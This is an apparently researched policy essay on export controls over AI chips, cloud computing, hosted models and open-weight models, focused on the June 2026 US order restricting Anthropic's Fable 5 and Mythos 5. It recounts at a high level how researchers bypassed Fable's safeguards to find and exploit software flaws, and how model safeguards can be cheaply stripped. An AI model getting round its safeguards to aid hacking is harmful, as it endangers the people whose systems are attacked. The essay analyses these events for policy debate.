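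The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks resale to prohibited buyers is more likely than usual. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report each month. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports must identify the parties, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports will give officials something close to a register of those deliveries.

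The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule mainly by the military value of advanced AI, including for weapons development and cyber-espionage. It is difficult to tell how much earlier chip controls achieved, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. US government evaluators put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the best American ones in May 2026, and in July found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to the July article in the National Law Review. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would have been smaller without them, and that rented chips helped to narrow it.

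The United States has meanwhile loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to export H200-class chips there case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a supplier can send China no more than half as many of a given product as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to buy a limited number of chips that it could not rent in bulk abroad without a licence. This makes some sense if the aim is to limit the total computing power available to China, but less if any access to such chips is considered dangerous.

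### Whether Commerce may regulate remote access

The bureau relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. But renting out computing time is a service, and the customer receives no chip. The bureau itself had earlier advised that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

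The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let it control cloud access to chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. WilmerHale thinks this makes it unclear whether the bureau has authority for everything in the rule. The government also seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

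The bureau's legal authority is strongest when somebody ships a chip. Export law has long let the bureau require a licence for an item because of how the recipient will use it, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one such use. The bureau also has a reasonable argument that it can regulate chips already abroad, because its regulations count a change in an item's use as an in-country transfer. The German data centre in the example changes the use of its chips when it takes on the Chinese customer.

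That argument does not easily cover a data centre that was already serving a Chinese company and continues to do so, because the centre has not shipped or changed anything. WilmerHale notes that the bureau did not identify which existing prohibition such a centre would violate by continuing without a licence.

The bureau also claims that part of the restriction is not new. A 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and the bureau now says this always covered data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to feel misled, though the bureau can reply that the 2023 rule was more specific than that advice.

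A court may never settle the question. The 2018 Act exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so a challenger would probably have to show that the bureau clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Congress could also end the dispute by passing the bill.

### Chips at home and the right to compute

No known US law requires a resident to have a licence to own AI chips or run them at home. The National Law Review explains that the November rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply even to large data centres in the United States. Somebody in Ohio needs permission to send controlled chips to China, but can lawfully keep them in the basement and run a downloaded model on them. Enthusiasts also have far less computing power than the rule's threshold. Reaching it would take more than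 2,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300.

Some state legislators want to rule out such a licence in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, limits the government's power to restrict people from privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes. The state may impose such a restriction only if it is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety.

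The Act gives examples of compelling interests. The state may act against fraud and deception, protect people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and deal with nuisances from data centres, such as noise. It may also require safeguards where AI controls critical infrastructure, and the Act itself requires operators of such systems to have a risk management policy. These are only examples, so Montana could still defend a licence for a model that was shown to help people make biological weapons, but it would have to explain why a less restrictive rule would not be enough.

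Legislators in other states took up the idea in 2025. A New Hampshire proposal would have added a right to compute to the state constitution, and Ohio legislators introduced a bill similar to Montana's. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, adopted its own version.

These measures offer much weaker protection than gun owners get from the Second Amendment, which binds Congress as well as the states. Federal law overrides state law, so Montana's Act could not stop Congress from licensing AI chips or models. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the Act or add exceptions, since it is an ordinary statute. For now it mainly protects residents against state agencies and local governments, none of which is known to have tried to license home computing.

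## The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign national could use two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement under export law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chips. Because both models were hosted, the order restricted their use rather than possession of their weights.

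### From a voluntary review to a licence

On 2 June, ten days before the order on Anthropic's models, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days in advance and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article in Transformer, notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

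Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, refuses many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 refuses fewer. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of infrastructure providers and organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing, a programme it ran "in collaboration with the US government". No licence requirement applied to either model at that point.

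The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. One official said the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

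The letter did not bar American citizens or permanent residents from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone that night.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first.

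Sources disagree about what happened next. S&P Global wrote in July that the department had "partially reversed" the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick had confirmed a relaxation of the controls and had described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The controls on both models ended on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes a post from that day in which Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had notified it of the change. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick rescinded both bans, as does Cyber Security News, which quoted the department's withdrawal letter.

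The confusion probably arose because the two models returned on different terms. Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 had returned only for a set of US organisations after the approval of 26 June, and that the company was still coordinating with the government to give other partners access at home and abroad. By then this coordination was an arrangement between the company and officials, no longer a licence requirement.

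### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which Commerce can send to an individual company without first inviting public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop exporters sending chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had not used one before to cut off every foreign national.

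The letter cited two provisions. One of them, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick said there was such a risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he did not say what evidence he had or what those services might do with the models.

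The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It does not limit the controls to particular countries, so it fits a worldwide order better than section 744.22(b) does.

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned both grounds in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before it identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed and how long a decision would take.

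The government had a reason to reach beyond the listed countries, because a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer could evade a ban limited to users in China and Russia by opening an account in a third country. But an officer with a borrowed American identity could evade the wider ban too. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds some public evidence for the risk of military-intelligence use, since the models reportedly had offensive hacking capabilities. But it says that using that risk to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, was unprecedented.

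### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only if something is exported. Suppose a Canadian programmer on a temporary visa in Seattle asks Fable 5 to check some code. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to her counts as exporting it to Canada. She receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce's order therefore depends on treating the use of a model as a release of its technology.

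The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier advice on cloud computing, however, suggests that the bureau lacks power over remote access. Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, including one from 2011, and notes that companies widely relied on them and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which also suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power.

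Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the bureau's 2016 rule on what counts as a release. Under the rule, theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A customer who could in principle learn something about Fable's design by questioning it has at most this kind of access.

The government's best reply is that distillation lets a competitor reproduce some of a model's abilities from its answers, without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so dismissing the danger would be awkward for the company.

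The Harvard article responds by comparing a hosted model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, much as a competitor can distil a model from its answers. Yet the export regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If giving someone a whole program as object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why giving them a few of a model's answers should be.

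The comparison is limited because the regulations exclude object code by choice, which doesn't oblige the bureau to treat every other indirect route the same way. Still, because distillation needs so many answers, it is a far better reason to limit bulk use than to ban a programmer who asks ten questions a day.

A second argument for the government concerns the model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some software for breaking into computers is controlled. If a model tells a foreign customer how to build such software, the answer may be controlled technology, and the company has plainly released it to the customer.

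This theory avoids the difficulty about access, but it covers only dangerous answers, and most chatbot answers are not dangerous. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. That argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the letter did not make it for either model. It named the models themselves as the controlled items and did not identify any controlled product that their answers would help someone build.

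The order had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Weights are much closer to what export law normally means by technology, so showing them to a foreign engineer probably counts as a release. Commerce did not cite ECCN 4E091, its unenforced export category for weights. Rozenshtein warns that a control on employees could exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

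Anthropic might also have argued that export rules do not apply to software that is already widely available. But this exception is hard to combine with the company's best argument, that customers receive no software when they use Fable. If that is right, letting customers use Fable does not make its software available to them.

The government could have used sanctions law instead, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. According to the Harvard article, this probably would not have worked better. The sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

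Commerce thus had a plausible basis for restricting the weights and certain dangerous answers, but a weak one for the order it issued. The department has never published a legal defence of the letter, so some of the arguments for it come from outside lawyers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

The only known lawsuit against the letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and has a development team in Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC. It said losing Fable 5 had disrupted its business and asked the court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials.

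Anthropic was not a party to *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. It was negotiating with the administration and publicly thanked officials for working to resolve the matter. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal. No court therefore decided whether using a hosted model can be an export, and Commerce can make the same claim again.

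Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the department's most detailed public explanation at a House committee hearing that S&P Global reported on 17 July. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. Kessler said that no such review took place before the June letter and none was required, because is-informed letters follow a different process.

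That describes how the bureau usually handles such letters, but it does not fully answer the four House members' question about the separate procedure for emerging technologies in the 2018 Act. Commerce relied on both provisions, and a court might have required Commerce to follow the stricter procedure for one of them.

At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters rather than rules that apply equally to everyone. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

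### The government's reasons and doubts about its motive

David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the administration's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only when it refused. Sacks said that bypassing the safeguards allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and he accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety.

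Kessler gave a similar reason, saying the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He did not confirm the role of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had reportedly raised the matter with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and cited its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

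The worry was reasonable, because Anthropic itself claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Amazon also had less reason than an ordinary competitor to exaggerate the problem, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

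Anthropic disputed how serious this failure was. It reported that several less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, foreign intelligence services could get elsewhere almost everything the order denied them.

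Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published evidence against them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This agreement would weaken the case for a worldwide ban, but Anthropic has given the only public account of it.

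Government pressure led Anthropic to fix the problem by training a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that this stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also made Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It is unclear why this work required cutting off every customer, unless Anthropic had indeed refused to do it when asked.

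The order also set no standard for how serious a bypass must be before the state steps in. Anthropic says that no company can make a model completely resistant, and that a rule against every narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. It has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first test if Anthropic's account is correct. A company that wants to keep selling its model benefits from low scores, so officials would need to be able to check them.

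Doubts about the motive for the order come mainly from an earlier dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models because it feared they could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". A White House spokesperson said Trump would not let a company dictate how the military operates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

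Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the supply chain risk designation was illegal. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them, and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also called the measure unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government was expected to contest the ruling, and a narrower case by Anthropic was still before an appeals court in Washington.

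Lin's ruling concerned the Pentagon's designation, not the June letter, which came from another department and cited a specific technical report. Still, Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and in mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

Other evidence suggests that security was a real concern. The administration withdrew the order once Anthropic had added safeguards, which it would have had less reason to do if it had only wanted to punish the company. It also asked OpenAI to limit a new model the same month. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties, but according to Sacks, Anthropic had received a request first. Hostility to Anthropic may have made officials more willing to use their harshest tool without being the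 cause of their concern.

### Choosing who may use a model

The United States came closest to licensing the users of an AI model in the annex to the letter of 26 June. The annex listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 and let their foreign employees use it. This was in effect an operation control, though Commerce imposed it through export law and addressed it to the provider. The users did not apply for anything, and there was no published rule on how to qualify.

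Under the rule, an American company with only American staff did not need to be on the list, because its use of Mythos 5 would not have involved a foreign person. But Anthropic restored access only to the approved organisations, so a rule about foreigners gave officials a way to influence which Americans got the model.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a known legal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 first to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved, which suggests a larger official role than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and, according to Axios, said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

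In September OpenAI judged that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. It said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. Other customers could use the model for other work.

| Restriction | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 offered only to selected defenders, 9 June | Anthropic, in collaboration with the government | None known |
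| No foreign person to use either model without a licence, 12 June | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Both models switched off for Americans too, 12 June | Anthropic, because it could not check nationality | A consequence of the order, not one of its terms |
| Mythos 5 exempted for listed organisations, 26 June | Commerce Department | Licence still required for other foreign persons |
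| GPT-5.6 released first to a small group, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None known |
| Mythos 5 still limited after 30 June | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| Astra's full cyber functions limited to testers, September | OpenAI | None known |

The requests carried more weight after 12 June. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the June executive order. A company that has seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight may treat a request almost as an order. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, a share of its computing power for testing and research, and prompt warnings about serious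 bypasses.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) interprets this as a shift from asking whether a model should exist to asking who may use it, and for what. He points out that such a system makes companies the gatekeepers. They must check their users, judge their intentions and watch for misuse, although they earn money from the people they admit. A police chief who grants firearms certificates has no such financial interest, but knows much less about what certificate holders do with their guns than an AI provider knows about its customers.

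Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block an unsafe model, as long as it acts under a statute and on technical evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power days before the letter arrived, along with protection against political favouritism. The letter offered little of that protection. An organisation left off Lutnick's list had no stated criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal, whereas a British gun owner can ask a court to review the police's decision.

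The scale of the shutdown may have helped to end it, because a long ban on a leading American product could have shaken confidence in the whole industry. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans and blocked only foreigners, and officials would have been under less pressure to lift the order.

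## Open-weight models that anyone can download

Keeping a downloaded model on one's own computer is the use of AI most like owning a weapon. An American can do so without a licence and without any official knowing, and she breaks the law only if she does something harmful with the model. People in Britain could keep rifles on much the same terms before 1920. Between 2024 and 2026 the US government went from monitoring such models to considering bans on particular Chinese ones.

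### From monitoring to talk of bans

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration not to restrict the publication of weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it told officials to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. It assessed *marginal risk*, meaning how much harm an open-weight model makes possible beyond what people can already do with hosted models, search engines and other tools. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights six months later for similar reasons.

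Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much stricter bill in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a strong open-weight model. It would have banned importing AI technology from China, exporting it there, and doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Illegal imports and exports would have carried export law's criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Fines for joint research would have reached $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company.

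News reports warned that a bill in Congress could make downloading DeepSeek a crime, since getting a file from a Chinese server looks a lot like importing it. The bill's import ban would have restricted transfers, so people who already had the weights when it took effect could have kept and run them. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026.

The idea of a ban returned in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Rogin and Frankel reported in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that K3 scored only three points below the best American model on a widely used index. They also found that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled nearly 60 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. American companies accused Chinese developers of building their models partly by distillation.

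The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and there was also talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to the legal website Lawfare.

None of this had produced a ban by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a response of technical defences against distillation, procurement bans and support for American competitors. A procurement ban stops the government from using a model but does not restrict private users. The administration had also not added Chinese developers to the Entity List in response to the distillation claims. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and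 technology. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on it, but Americans could still download Zhipu's models because the list restricts only exports to a company.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. They recommended, among other things, building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, and punishing illicit extraction from American models. As of 4 December, no known federal rule stopped a private person from downloading a Chinese model or running it at home.

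### Evidence of harm since 2024

Much of the committees' case is about hacking. An American AI company had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. That company competes with Zhipu, but the standards agency NIST also judged the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The committees estimated that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

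They concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Yet their example implies a gap of about five months, which is within the range British testers estimated a year earlier. The gap matters more now because the models of five months ago were already dangerous.

Criminals use open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The House committees also cite breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

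These cases are stronger evidence than NTIA had in 2024, but they don't fully meet its test because nobody has shown what the same hackers would have achieved with a hosted model or ordinary hacking tools.

### The July letter and the companies behind it

On 24 July a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined later. Lawfare counted more than 230 companies and organisations as signatories.

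The signatories argued that open weights let a hospital or small business adapt a model to its needs, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argued that defenders need models as strong as those attackers have, that outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure". That month, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack, which supports part of the security argument.

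The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it still asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". By the time someone demonstrates that an open-weight model causes harm, many people will already have copies.

Many signatories had a commercial interest. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits when many small developers buy chips. OpenAI also signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on both companies.

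Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban on open weights and favours chip controls, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. Anthropic argues that the danger of an authoritarian government using AI for military superiority or repression does not depend on whether the model has open weights. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army, which a ban on open weights would not prevent. Hindustan Times notes that Amodei's preferred measures favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

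Think tanks that don't sell AI models have reached conclusions similar to the letter's. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would leave other countries to lead in open models. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the threat restrictions pose to innovation and liberty outweighs the security risk.

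Several proposals fall between a ban and no rules. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would base how openly a developer releases a model on an assessment of its risks. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open-weight developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would give American companies the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk tests. All three proposals would place obligations on the publisher and leave people who download the model free to use it.

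### China begins to control its own weights

While Americans debated whether to keep Chinese models out, the Chinese government considered limiting foreign access to them. According to The Wire China (2026), Reuters reported on 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their best models, possibly by barring their public release. Nine days later President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi also demanded security and controllability in the same speech, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

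On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines these tests.

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with at least 10^26 operations | None known; the largest had used about a fifth of that | Undercounts efficient designs |
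| At least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights) | Four | A developer can stay just below the line |
| In the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on the ranking | Names no ranking body, and rankings disagree |

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover ordinary models, which the top-ten test avoids. But a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will rank in the top ten, and a model can rank that high without being dangerous.

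China's draft export rule exempts technology that is already public, for example through open-source release, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The government also promises streamlined procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the government could later slow down or refuse even automatic licences.

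Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or app. Washington's June order on Anthropic, by contrast, had stopped foreigners from using hosted models. A government that lets foreigners use a hosted model but not obtain its weights keeps them dependent on a company it can control.

The ministry said the controls were meant to reduce the risk of criminals or hostile groups attacking critical infrastructure. That purpose fits its proposal for an outright ban on exporting certain AI tools for generating malicious code. It does not explain why the same package covers chip design and solar panels, which suggests that the ministry also wanted to protect Chinese industry.

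The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The rule has not stopped open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

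Chinese companies have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had announced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot published models with weaker hacking abilities. Alibaba's decision may owe as much to business as to regulation, since it had kept earlier flagship models closed before the October draft existed. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's support for open models. So far, access to new Chinese models has narrowed only slightly. If it narrowed further, the United States would have less need for a ban, but anyone who wanted the existing models would still have them.

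### What it takes to run a large model

A computer that runs a model needs enough memory to hold its weights. The amount is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Developers often store a parameter in two bytes, but users can compress it to half a byte with some loss of quality. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The computer also needs some memory for the conversation.

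| Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that can hold it | Typical owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB | Enthusiasts |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB | Professionals |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight H100 chips (640 GB) | Companies, universities |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Three such servers (1,920 GB) | Larger companies, cloud providers |

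Laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters were due on sale in autumn 2026, according to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. A server with eight H100s costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so few individuals own one, but anyone with money can rent the chips. At $3 an hour per chip, the 24 H100s in the last row would cost $72 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The new American rule on remote access would not apply to them, because 24 chips is only about 3 per cent of the number that triggers it.

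People who are willing to wait can also run a large model on cheaper hardware. Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only a small part of the network for each step. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time. At half a byte per parameter, the computer has to read 47.5 gigabytes of weights for every *token*, or fragment of a word, that the model produces. A fast home computer that reads them from its drive at 7 gigabytes a second would need about seven seconds per token, or well over an hour for a 500-word answer. That is too slow for conversation or a fast-moving cyberattack, but might be tolerable for someone who wants one dangerous set of instructions.

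Keeping a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights, compressed in this way, fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Controls on possession would therefore cover many people who could not run the model, and the police would be very unlikely to find them. Controls on operation would cover fewer people and larger machines, but a machine running a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted model.

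### Banning the hosts or banning the owners

A ban on hosting and business use would be much easier to enforce. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, has called such a ban feasible. Cloud companies advertise the models they offer, and large companies have lawyers, auditors and contracts they don't want to lose. The House committees got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes coding software, just by asking which models they used and why.

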